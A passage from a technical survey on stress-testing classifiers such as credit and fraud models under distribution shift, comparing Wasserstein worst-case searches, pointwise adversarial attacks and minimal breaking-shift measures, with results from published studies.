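If some mistakes are worse than others, the tester sorts cases by the loss added per unit of distance moved. Suppose the lender counts an approved defaulter as ten times as bad as a rejected good payer. A defaulter 20 points from approval then comes before a good payer 4 points from rejection, because moving the defaulter adds twice as much loss per point.

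Keeping the outcomes fixed is riskier in a worst-case search than in a mean shift, because the search favors changes that make predictions disagree with the original outcomes. It may lower a defaulter's debt ratio from 45% to 10% and count the model's prediction of repayment as an error, although someone with so little debt might well have repaid. The tester should check the records that moved furthest before attributing their errors to the model.

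### Searching with queries alone

The sorting is fast, but finding $c_i$ can be difficult. If the model is a neural network whose parameters the tester can see, the tester can use its gradients to find which small changes raise the loss fastest. A lender with black-box access can't compute gradients directly, but if the model is smooth, the lender can estimate them by raising and lowering each feature slightly and comparing the outputs. This takes two queries per feature at every step.

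Gradient estimates don't work for tree models, which are common in credit scoring. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so a small change in income usually leaves the score unchanged. Access to the full model file doesn't help, because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The search has to try larger changes and measure their effect on the score.

Le and colleagues mention two existing black-box methods, Boundary Attack and Square Attack. Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original input, using only the model's decisions. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. A table has no patches, so the tester would have to change random groups of columns instead.

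Bisection is a simpler method that starts with one row the model predicts correctly and another with the same outcome that it predicts incorrectly. The tester queries the point halfway between them. If the model is wrong there, the tester repeats the process on the half nearer the correctly predicted row, and otherwise on the other half. Twelve queries locate a switch from right to wrong to within 1/4,096 of the original gap. This works for numeric columns but not for categorical ones such as occupation, which have no halfway point between values.

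The tester can also gather a finite pool of candidate rows and query the model once on each. A candidate's prediction doesn't depend on which test row moves there, so a pool of 20,000 candidates takes 20,000 queries, however large the test set is. The tester computes the distances without the model. Using the test set itself as the pool needs no further queries, because the tester already has its predictions. Every row then moves to a real applicant with the same outcome, so the shifted distribution is a reweighting of the test set. But the nearest misclassified applicant in the data may be much further away than the nearest possible error.

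With candidates $y_{ij}$ for each row, the tester allocates the mass with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

$$\max_{\pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\ell(y_{ij})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\ \text{for every } i,\qquad\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(z_i,y_{ij})^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that row $i$ sends to its candidate $j$, and each row's own position is one of its candidates. The program works for any loss, including one that keeps rising as a row moves further. It has $n+1$ constraints besides the condition that no mass is negative, and a linear program of this kind has a best solution with at most as many non-zero values as constraints. Since every row needs at least one destination, at most one row in that solution has two, as in the example with ten applicants.

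Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, object that the linear program for a discrete worst case requires too much computation as the number of rows grows. This is less of a problem when the model is fixed and the candidates are given, because only the budget links one row to another. The tester can choose the best candidate for each row separately at a trial value of $\lambda$, then adjust $\lambda$ until the moves use up the budget. With 5,000 rows and 100 candidates each, a computer can compare the half a million numbers for one trial in well under a second.

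### A two-stage attack on image classifiers

Le and colleagues split their Wasserstein distributional attack into the same two stages. The first finds candidate points for each image, and the second allocates the mass to maximize the classification error within the ball. For finding candidates, they compare their own gradient-based search with existing attacks on neural networks, including W-PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss under a Wasserstein budget. They also refine the candidates with 12 steps of bisection.

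W-PGD can also run without the second stage. It then moves all of each image's mass to a single attack point, so it can't leave most of the mass in place and send the rest further away. Comparing the two versions shows what the allocation adds.

They tested 18 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers. Developers had trained most of the 18 to resist attacks. Ten networks classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, four classify those in CIFAR-100, and four classify the larger photographs in ImageNet. The ground distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The radius is 8/255 of the full brightness range for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of four networks in a W2 ball, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

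| Network | Unchanged images | W-PGD alone | W-PGD candidates, then allocation | Own candidates, then allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 58.72% | 46.35% | 42.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

Adding the allocation stage to W-PGD lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16 percentage points on 17 of the 18 networks. On the other network, W-PGD alone had already reduced accuracy to zero. Le and colleagues' own search gave the lowest accuracy in the W2 ball on all 18 networks, counting the tie at zero.

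An attack in an earlier version of the paper shows how much a poor allocation can reduce the number of errors. It moved half of every image's mass and left the other half in place. In a W1 ball of radius 8/255, WRN-94-16 had an accuracy of 65.25% under this attack and 28.53% under the later method, which uses the budget where it causes the most errors. Some of the difference may be due to better candidates.

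The best source of candidates varies. In the W1 ball, an existing attack lowered accuracy further than Le and colleagues' own search on two CIFAR-100 networks, to 1.86% rather than 2.29% on one and 1.69% rather than 2.90% on the other. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, W-PGD's candidates lowered accuracy to zero, while those from Le and colleagues' search left it at 1.30%. A tester can pool the candidates from every search, since extra candidates can never make the best allocation worse.

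The second stage maximizes the error rate itself. Developers usually train classifiers on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, but ranking models by their worst cross-entropy can reverse their ranking by worst error rate. Suppose one model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.49 on nine tenths of its worst population and 0.99 on the rest, while another gives it 0.51 everywhere. The first is wrong 90% of the time and the second never, but their average cross-entropies are 0.64 and 0.67, so the first ranks higher on cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that a reversal can occur even when one model's worst error rate is close to 100%, the other's is zero, and the tester solves the worst-case problem exactly. A lender that cares about wrong decisions should therefore use cross-entropy to look for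 candidates, if it helps, and the error rate to allocate the mass.

Le and colleagues did not test their method on tabular data. The allocation stage would work unchanged on a credit model because it needs only losses and distances, but the candidate search would need changes because it relies on gradients and assumes that every input can vary continuously. The size of the drops is also weak evidence about credit models, since an image has thousands of pixels an attacker can adjust and a loan application has perhaps twenty columns.

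### Networks that generate worst cases

A worst-case search has to start again for each new batch of rows. Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to do the moving instead. They drop the fixed radius and subtract a penalty for distance. For a fixed model, the problem is to find the map $T$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big],$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes movement cheaper. This is the inner search of the duality formula for W2 with $\lambda=1/(2\gamma)$. If the maximization is exact, the moved population is also the worst one in the W2 ball that just reaches it, so the tester can read off the radius afterwards as the root mean square of the moves.

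The algorithm moves each sample $x_i$ by small steps. With $v_i$ as its current position and $\eta$ as the step size, one step is

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta\Big(\nabla\ell(v_i)-\frac{1}{\gamma}(v_i-x_i)\Big).$$

The gradient pushes the sample towards a higher loss, and the second term pulls it back towards its starting point. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict $v_i$ from $x_i$, so that it can later move samples that were not in the training data. The theory behind the map assumes that the reference distribution has a density, because a map sends each point to one place and can't split its mass.

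Cheng and colleagues update the classifier and the map together, so their experiments are a form of robust training. A tester could freeze the classifier but would still need its gradients. Cheng and colleagues tried the method on 200 simulated points in two dimensions, 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. For the images, they moved compressed codes of 32 and 256 numbers instead of pixels. The steps converged, and the trained map turned unseen digits into shapes resembling other digits. They didn't test the method on real tabular data or measure how close the generated population came to the true worst case.

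*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, a tutorial by Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), presents such maps as a general way to build stressed distributions. One of its examples adds a constant to historical demand, which is the mean shift of the previous section. A rule like this still works for a tree model, but the trained maps don't, because the gradient used to move the rows is zero.

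### Lower and upper bounds on the worst loss

The worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the loss on any population that a search finds there. It may be higher, because the search can miss worse populations, so a low result may only mean that the search was poor. Suppose the search on the ten applicants finds an error for each of them, but always twice as far away as the nearest one. The first three moves then seem to use 4, 8 and 12 points, and the budget of 15 covers only two and a quarter of them. The tester reports a worst error rate of 32.5%, when the true figure is 43%.

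The duality formula gives an upper bound for every $\lambda$, but only if the tester finds the true supremum around each row. A query-based search returns the best value among the destinations it tried, which may be below the supremum. Minimizing over $\lambda$ with those values gives the same answer as the linear program on the same candidates, which is again a lower bound.

For an upper bound, the tester needs a guarantee about places that no query has reached. The usual one is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the loss never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. Since the average distance in a W1 ball is at most $\varepsilon$,

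$$\sup_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(P_0)}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(Z)]+L\,\varepsilon.$$

If the loss can rise by at most 0.02 per point of debt ratio, a shift within a radius of 5 can raise the average loss by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for W2, because a W2 ball lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius.

The bound can be loose. The earlier version of Le and colleagues' paper gives the example of a single observation at 2 and a loss whose slope is 1 for inputs below 1 and 1/2 for inputs above 1. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst loss in a W1 ball rises by only half the radius. They also derive constants for networks of rectified linear units, which are linear within each of finitely many regions, and state a condition under which the bound is exact. Their calculation requires the network's weights.

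A tester with only black-box access can't determine the constant $L$. The steepest change in output across many pairs of rows gives only a lower bound, because the model may be steeper between the rows tested. Tree models have no finite constant because their output jumps at each split. The error rate of any classifier that predicts more than one class has no finite constant either.

For error rates, a guaranteed distance can replace $L$. If the vendor can certify, for each correctly classified row, a distance within which the model makes no error, the tester can apply the shortest-distance-first rule to those distances to get an upper bound on the worst error rate. If the certified distances are half the true ones, the bound for the ten applicants is 55.3%. The poor search above found 32.5%, so the true worst error rate is between 32.5% and 55.3%.

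Anyone with access to a single decision tree can calculate the worst error rate exactly. Each leaf covers a box of feature values, and the nearest point of a box is easy to compute, which gives the distance from every row to its nearest error. An ensemble of several hundred trees divides the feature space into far too many boxes to check one by one. Certifying distances for an ensemble takes specialized software and access to the splits, so a lender that can only query the model has to ask the vendor for an upper bound on the error rate.

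## How this differs from attacks on single rows

Like a worst-case search, an adversarial attack moves rows towards a model's errors. This older test comes from security research. An attacker takes a row that the model gets right and looks for a small change that makes it get the row wrong. For example, an applicant who will probably default might round up her income and leave out a small debt so that the lender's model approves her.

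In a pointwise attack, the same limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every row separately. A perfect pointwise attack on a test set would produce an average loss of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sup_{z:\,d(z_i,z)\le\varepsilon}\ell(z).$$

Each row keeps its observed outcome, as in the worst-case search. When the loss counts errors, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of rows that the model still gets right under attack. Real attacks can miss errors, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

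### A limit on every row is a Wasserstein ball too

W1 and W2 average the distances that the mass travels. The Wasserstein distance of infinite order, W∞, depends only on the longest of them. It is the smallest value that the longest move can have under any plan:

$$W_\infty(P_0,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{i,j:\,\pi_{ij}>0}d(x_i,y_j).$$

For the four applicants in the first section, W1 is 10 whether everyone's debt ratio rises by 10 points or one applicant's rises by 40. W∞ is 10 in the first case and 40 in the second.

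*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes the W∞ ball as the set of distributions that can be produced from a given one by moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$. How far one row moves doesn't affect how far another may move. In the worst distribution in the ball, every row has therefore moved to the worst point within its own limit, and the average loss is the pointwise formula above. Kuhn and colleagues prove this equality. They also write the W∞ ball as a transport problem with a budget of zero, in which moves up to $\varepsilon$ have zero cost and longer moves have positive cost. With that ground cost, the duality formula of the previous section reduces to the pointwise loss.

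A continuous population needs extra conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) assumes the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers error counts. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which moving each point to a single place achieves the worst-case error rate for a two-class classifier. Splitting a row never strengthens a pointwise attack on a test set, but may be necessary to reach the worst case in a W1 or W2 ball.

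The W∞ ball lies inside the W2 ball of the same radius, because the longest move is never shorter than the root mean square of the moves, and both lie inside the W1 ball of that radius. The worst loss over the W1 ball is therefore at least as high as over the W2 ball, which is at least as high as over the W∞ ball. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) uses this connection to treat training against pointwise attacks as a special case of robust training over a Wasserstein ball.

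### A budget that the rows share

Suppose a model classifies five rows correctly, and their distances to the nearest error are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. If an attacker can move each row by at most 0.16, they can turn only the first row into an error, so the error rate is 1 in 5.

A W1 radius of 0.16 allows the same total movement, $5\times 0.16=0.8$, but the movement can be divided unevenly among the rows. The closest row needs only 0.1, which leaves 0.06 of its allowance unused. The two furthest rows are out of reach, so leaving them in place frees another 0.16 each, for a total of 0.38. This is exactly what the rows at 0.2 and 0.5 need beyond their own allowances. The three moves add up to 0.8, and the error rate is 3 in 5.

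In a W2 ball of radius 0.16, the squared distances can total at most $5\times 0.16^2=0.128$. The two closest rows use 0.01 and 0.04. The third would need 0.25, but only 0.078 is left, so only 31% of its mass moves. The error rate is $(2+0.31)/5$, or about 46%.

| Radius | Limit on every row (W∞) | W2 ball | W1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 79% | 87% |
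| 1 | 80% | 98.5% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.05, no row can be moved far enough to cause an error, so even a perfect pointwise attack finds none. But the W1 ball of the same radius contains a population on which the model is wrong 35% of the time. At equal radius, the W1 ball is the larger set, so its worst error rate has to be at least as high, and a higher rate doesn't make it the better test.

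*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) uses this idea to build an attack. Deep hedging uses neural networks to choose trades that offset financial risk, and the network's input is a path of prices. The attack gives each path its own budget and direction, and adjusts both while keeping the order-$p$ average of the budgets equal to the radius.

Whether a shared budget makes sense depends on what changes the rows. If thousands of applicants each exaggerate on their own application, a limit on every row fits better, because one applicant's restraint doesn't let another exaggerate more. A shared budget fits a fraud ring that spreads a fixed amount of effort over many applications, or a recession in which most applicants' finances hardly change and a few people's collapse.

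### Attackers and changing populations

A worst-case search with an average limit is still a kind of attack because it looks for errors, whereas a projection applies a change the tester has specified, without using the model, and may move rows away from errors as easily as towards them. Suppose the five rows have a single feature, age on a standardized scale, and the row at 0.1 becomes an error only if the person gets older. Raising the mean age by 0.16 then produces at most one error, and lowering it produces none. If the model had been wrong about a sixth row, the shift might have corrected that error. Monteiro and Loubes therefore describe their test bench as complementary to pointwise attacks.

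The two tests overlap for mean shifts. A mean shift moves every row by the same amount, so its W∞ distance equals its W1 and W2 distances. A pointwise attacker with a limit of 0.16 could therefore also produce the population that results from raising the mean by 0.16. A vendor's guarantee that no prediction changes when a row moves by up to $\varepsilon$ covers every mean shift of up to $\varepsilon$, but not quantile shifts of the same W2 size. In the earlier wage example, the closest population with a lower median was at a W2 distance of about 37, but some people's wages fell by nearly \$200.

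| | Pointwise attack | Worst-case search | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause of the change | Someone who edits each row separately | An attacker with a shared budget, or an unknown change in the population | A population change that the tester expects |
| Limit | The same for every row | An average over all rows | None; the distance is a result |
| Output | Robust accuracy and the altered rows | The worst loss found and the population that causes it | The model's predictions on one shifted population |
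| A good result | The attack found few errors close to the rows | The search found no harmful population within the radius | The model responds acceptably to this one change |
| A bad result | Small edits can change many decisions | A harmful population exists, but may never occur | The model will respond badly if the expected change happens |

A few errors from a pointwise attack with a small limit aren't a defect in themselves, because any classifier with a threshold can have rows next to it. For example, if a model declines everyone with a debt ratio above 40%, moving an applicant from 39.9% to 40.1% reverses the decision. The lender should worry if many rows are that close to the threshold, or if applicants can easily make the necessary change.

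A bad result from a projection is easier to act on because the tester chose a change that might happen. But without observed outcomes for the shifted rows, the tester often has to judge the predictions by whether they look reasonable. A good result applies only to the change that was tested.

### Early distributional attacks on image classifiers

For several years, researchers used Wasserstein balls to motivate training methods for neural networks but evaluated the trained networks with pointwise attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, Jiang and colleagues pointed out this mismatch and proposed what they believed was the first attack that uses the whole ball. Le and colleagues later used this attack, W-PGD, as a baseline.

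Its first step shows how a smooth loss changes the way an attacker spends the budget. Let $g_i$ be the size of the loss gradient at row $i$. The attack moves each row in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a W2 ball it moves row $i$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}g_j^2}},$$

while a pointwise attack moves every row by $\varepsilon$. Take two rows with gradients of 1 and 7. The pointwise attack raises the average loss by about $(1+7)\varepsilon/2=4\varepsilon$. The W2 attack moves the first row by $\varepsilon/5$ and the second by $7\varepsilon/5$, and raises the loss by about $5\varepsilon$. This works only for small moves and, like other gradient methods, not for tree models.

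Bai and colleagues attacked dozens of networks from RobustBench with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They measured the change to an image by the largest change to any pixel value, with a radius of 8/255, and by the Euclidean distance, with a radius of 1/2. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for the pointwise results.

| Distance between images | Average accuracy, limit on every image | Average accuracy, W2 ball |
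|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Accuracy under W-PGD depended heavily on the loss. With distance measured by the largest pixel change, average accuracy in the W2 ball was 61.32% when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 79.00% when it used another common loss, based on the margin between classes. Both figures are higher than under the pointwise attack. The W2 ball contains every population that a pointwise attacker can produce, so the true accuracy in the ball can't be higher, and these attacks must have missed many errors. They used budget on images that the network already misclassified. Bai and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 45.46% by setting the loss to a constant once an image is misclassified, which leaves more of the budget for other images. Later attacks by Le and colleagues showed that this figure was still too high.

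Bai and colleagues also estimated the drop in accuracy using only the gradients. This took about half a second for 100 images on one common type of network, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. They intended the estimate as a lower bound on accuracy, but it holds only for small radii. At a radius of 8/255, the estimate exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks.

### Pointwise attacks on tabular models

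Recent work on tables has concentrated on pointwise attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on three datasets: loan applications, phishing web addresses, and survival in intensive care. Two of the nine, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are foundation models. They were pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new rows by comparing them with labelled rows that the user supplies. The other seven include XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a random forest.

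The strongest attack in the study, CAA, first follows the model's gradients and then runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate rows and keeps the best. The altered rows must satisfy each dataset's rules about which rows are possible. Tree models have no gradients, so only the evolutionary search applies to them. Each row could change by at most 0.5, and Djilani and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of rows in the positive class that a model classified correctly before and after the attack. Djilani and colleagues call this robust accuracy, although it leaves out the negative class.

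| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

Some of the apparent robustness comes from weak attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested the other models on loan applications they had altered to fool VIME, another of the neural networks. The random forest classified only 6.5% of these rows correctly, compared with 27.5% under the attack designed for it. XGBoost classified 10.2% correctly, about the same as under its own attack. A lender that can't see inside a vendor's tree model could therefore train a neural network on similar data, attack it, and submit the altered rows to the vendor's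 model. This doesn't always work. On web addresses, XGBoost correctly classified 72.9% of the rows that fooled VIME.

On the web address data, raising the evolutionary search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 1 made little difference except on the intensive care data, so for these models, lengthening the search may expose more errors than loosening the limit.

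*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used four financial datasets, two kinds of model (a small neural network and XGBoost) and an ensemble that averages their predictions with those of a logistic regression. Each processed feature could change by at most 0.1, where numeric features have a standard deviation of 1. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, that is a year and a half, so even a perfect result would be little evidence of how a model performs on an applicant population ten years older.

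Fraud is rare, so Zeng and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks fraudulent rows above legitimate ones. A gradient attack lowered the neural network's score from 0.433 to 0.075 on online transactions, from 0.626 to 0.005 on simulated card payments, and from 0.308 to 0.105 on loans. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positive rows, which is 20% for the loans, so the attacked network ranked them worse than random. It hadn't been much better than random before the attack.

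Most of the altered rows in that attack broke the datasets' rules. On the loan data, an average of only 3.7 altered rows obeyed the rules and changed the network's prediction. When the attack followed the rules at every step and changed only columns that a borrower can influence, it found an average of 2,832.3 such rows, from a test set of about 26,800.

On online transactions, restricting the attack to columns the attacker controls had the opposite effect, reducing the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. This is good news for a fraud team, because the network seems to rely on columns that a fraudster can't change. The result is little help in predicting the effect of population shifts, which can change any column. An applicant can't edit his age or credit bureau record, for example, but the next group of applicants may be older and have worse records.

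The results for XGBoost depend heavily on the attack. On card fraud, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another black-box attack, which needs only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump normally looks for the smallest change to a row that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size, so larger changes may explain part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on only some of the datasets, as a cross-check.

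### Whether passing one test means passing the other

In principle, a low worst error rate in a W1 or W2 ball guarantees a low error rate under pointwise attacks with the same radius and ground distance, but the reverse is false. Suppose one model has its nearest error 0.17 away from each of five rows, while another has an error 0.1 away from one row and 5 away from the other four. With a limit of 0.16 on every row, the first model makes no errors and the second makes one. In a W1 ball of radius 0.16, which limits the average distance moved across rows, the first has a worst error rate of 94% and the second 23%. A lender that chose by the pointwise result would pick the model that does far worse in the W1 ball.

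An image classifier that is more accurate than another under a pointwise attack can be less accurate under a distributional one. In the 2023 results of Bai and colleagues, one network had an accuracy of 51.56% under the pointwise attack and 29.66% in the W2 ball, while another had 43.93% and 37.86%. Two other networks were almost level under the pointwise attack, at 66.58% and 66.11%, but about 11 points apart in the W2 ball, at 47.97% and 59.34%. Stronger distributional attacks might change these gaps.

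Improving robustness to distributional attacks can reduce robustness to attacks on single inputs. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained five networks against attacks in a W2 ball. Accuracy in that ball rose by 1 to 10 points for all five. Pointwise robust accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for two networks and fell by 1 to 3 points for the three whose original developers had used extra training images. The abstract's statement that the method maintains pointwise robustness slightly overstates the results for those three.

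For tabular models, there seems to be no published study that runs both kinds of test on the same models, so how often they disagree is unknown. But a pointwise result does imply something about the worst-case search. Suppose an attack with a limit of $\varepsilon$ turns a share $f$ of the rows from right to wrong. A tester who moves only those rows and leaves the rest in place gets a population with

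$$W_1\le f\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{f}.$$

On loans, the attack by Djilani and colleagues changed XGBoost's predictions from right to wrong on at least 57.6% of positive rows, moving each row by at most 0.5. A W1 ball of radius 0.29 around the positive rows, or a W2 ball of radius 0.38, therefore contains a population in which XGBoost misclassifies about 90% of rows. The radii needed may be much smaller, because many rows probably moved further than necessary.

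The same calculation can't show that a model is safe, because a pointwise attack at one limit doesn't measure how far beyond that limit the next errors lie. Researchers could measure this by recording the distance from each row to the nearest error they find. The share of distances below a limit gives the pointwise error rate, and the same distances give the worst error rate in a W1 or W2 ball, as in the previous section. One set of searches would therefore be enough to compare the two tests on any tabular classifier.

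## Finding the smallest shift that causes failure

A lender may know that it would withdraw a model with a 40% error rate, but have little idea how far its applicant data will shift. Blanchet and colleagues therefore fix an unacceptable loss $r$ and look for the smallest shift that raises the model's average loss to $r$. They measure the model's stability by the size of that shift, so a larger value means a more stable model.

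If rows can only move, this is the worst-case search in reverse. Write $V(\varepsilon)$ for the worst average loss in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The breaking shift then has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(r)=\min\{\varepsilon : V(\varepsilon)\ge r\}.$$

For the five rows in the previous section, reaching a 40% error rate requires moving two rows. The two shortest moves are 0.1 and 0.2, so the smallest W1 radius that allows this error rate is $0.3/5=0.06$.

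The choice of threshold can change which model looks more stable. Of the two models compared in the previous section, the first had an error 0.17 away from every row, and the second had an error 0.1 away from one row and 5 away from the rest. Reaching an error rate of 20% takes a W1 radius of 0.034 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. Reaching 40% takes 0.068 for the first and 1.02 for the second. A lender unsure of its threshold should compute the breaking shift for several.

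Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, compare the search for a breaking shift to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The causal claim was credible because an unmeasured factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain away the link. Somebody still had to judge what was realistic, and a lender that knows the size of the smallest breaking shift also has to judge whether a shift that large is realistic.

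### Moving rows and reweighting them

A lender's applicants may become more indebted, and more of them may also come from a group that the lender has always served. Blanchet and colleagues allow both changes in one shift. Each row $z_i$ gets a destination $z_i'$ and a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1 and must still average 1 afterwards. The cost of the shift is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\theta_1\,w_i\,d(z_i,z_i')^2+\theta_2\,\big(w_i\log w_i-w_i+1\big)\Big],$$

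and the weighted average loss at the destinations must be at least $r$. The price of moving is $\theta_1$ and the price of reweighting is $\theta_2$. A row that counts double costs twice as much to move, and changing a row's outcome has an infinite cost. Because the weights average 1, the second term averages to $\theta_2$ times the relative entropy between the new weights and the old ones.

If $\theta_1$ is infinite, no row can move and the size of the shift is $\theta_2$ times the relative entropy. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, all weights stay at 1 and the size is $\theta_1$ times the squared W2 distance. Blanchet and colleagues hold $1/\theta_1+1/\theta_2$ constant, at 5 in their experiments, so the finite parameter is 0.2 in both cases. The data don't determine how to weigh a squared distance against a relative entropy, so a tester should report results for several settings of $\theta_1$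 and $\theta_2$.

Moving rows and reweighting them together can produce a smaller shift than doing either alone. Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten rows, a second row is 0.5 away from an error, and the other eight are much further away. The tester wants an error rate of 20%, and the multipliers on moving and reweighting are both 0.4. Moving the second row to the error gives a shift of size $0.4\times0.5^2/10=0.010$. Doubling the weight of the misclassified row gives a shift of about 0.018. The smallest shift, at 0.0088, raises the misclassified row's share of the total weight from 10% to 12.5% and moves about three quarters of the second row's mass.

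Blanchet and colleagues plotted the resulting distributions for a logistic regression on 200 simulated points in two dimensions, with a cross-entropy of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. Reweighting alone put most of the additional weight on a few points near the decision boundary, while movement alone shifted many points a long way. When the penalties on moving and reweighting points were both 0.4, the moves were moderate and the weight was less concentrated.

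### Reducing the search to one number

For the relative-entropy version, they derive the dual problem

$$\max_{h\ge 0}\Big\{h\,r-\theta_2\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\frac{g_i(h)}{\theta_2}\Big)\Big\},\qquad g_i(h)=\sup_{z}\big\{h\,\ell(z)-\theta_1\,d(z_i,z)^2\big\}.$$

The multiplier $h$ is a reward per unit of loss, and $g_i(h)$ is the largest gain row $i$ can get after subtracting the penalty for its move. At the best $h$, each row goes to the point that gives it this gain, and its weight is proportional to $\exp(g_i(h)/\theta_2)$. In the example with ten rows, the best $h$ is 0.1, which equals the penalty for moving the whole second row to the point where the model gets it wrong. Staying and moving are then equally good for that row, so it can split between the two points.

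The appendix proves the duality for a finite test set under the assumption that $r$ is below the model's current average loss, but the breaking shift is then zero. The assumption looks like a mistake, because the argument should work whenever some permitted population has a loss above $r$.

When the loss counts errors, the gain simplifies to

$$g_i(h)=\max(0,\;h-\theta_1 c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the squared distance from row $i$ to its nearest error. The tester needs no gradients once these distances are known, and the same list serves every threshold and every pair of prices. A lender with black-box access can look for the distances with the query methods described earlier. A search that misses the nearest errors overstates the model's stability. If it finds every error at twice the true distance and rows can only move, the reported cost is four times too high.

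For other losses, Blanchet and colleagues alternate between several gradient steps that move the rows and one step that adjusts $h$. This requires access to the model's gradients, so it fails on decision trees, and they leave tree ensembles to later work. Commercial language models don't expose their gradients either, so Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, generated a finite list of alternative wordings for each question and took the maximum over that list. The same approach would work for a vendor's tree model, with a list of candidate rows in place of the wordings.

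### Measures that only reweight

With an infinite $\theta_1$, the criterion reduces to two earlier measures. One, from Namkoong and colleagues, is the smallest relative entropy needed to raise the average loss to the threshold. The solution is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each row's weight by $e^{\lambda \ell(z_i)}$ and rescales the weights. Finding $\lambda$ takes a one-dimensional search, and the model needs to run only once on each test row.

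*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) measures how small a shift would change the sign of a statistical quantity, such as a regression coefficient. The score is $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for the closest distribution at which the quantity is zero, so a score near 1 means that a tiny shift would change the sign. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets with almost the same fitted slope and the same p-value. Their scores were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the sign of the slope is much easier to change in two of the datasets than in the other two.

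For an error rate, reweighting alone reveals very little. Raising the error rate from $p$ to $r$ always costs

$$r\log\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p},$$

so any two models with the same accuracy get the same score. For a rise from 18% to 40%, the relative entropy is 0.132. If a model makes no errors on the test set, no reweighting can produce any. To separate models of equal accuracy, the tester needs a graded loss such as cross-entropy, or the expected error given certain features, which Namkoong and colleagues suggest.

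Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating scores above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the cutoff should depend on the shifts one expects. They designed the cutoff for statistical parameters, and it would be strict for error rates. If an error rate of 40% counts as failure, a classifier would need an initial error rate below about 6% to count as stable.

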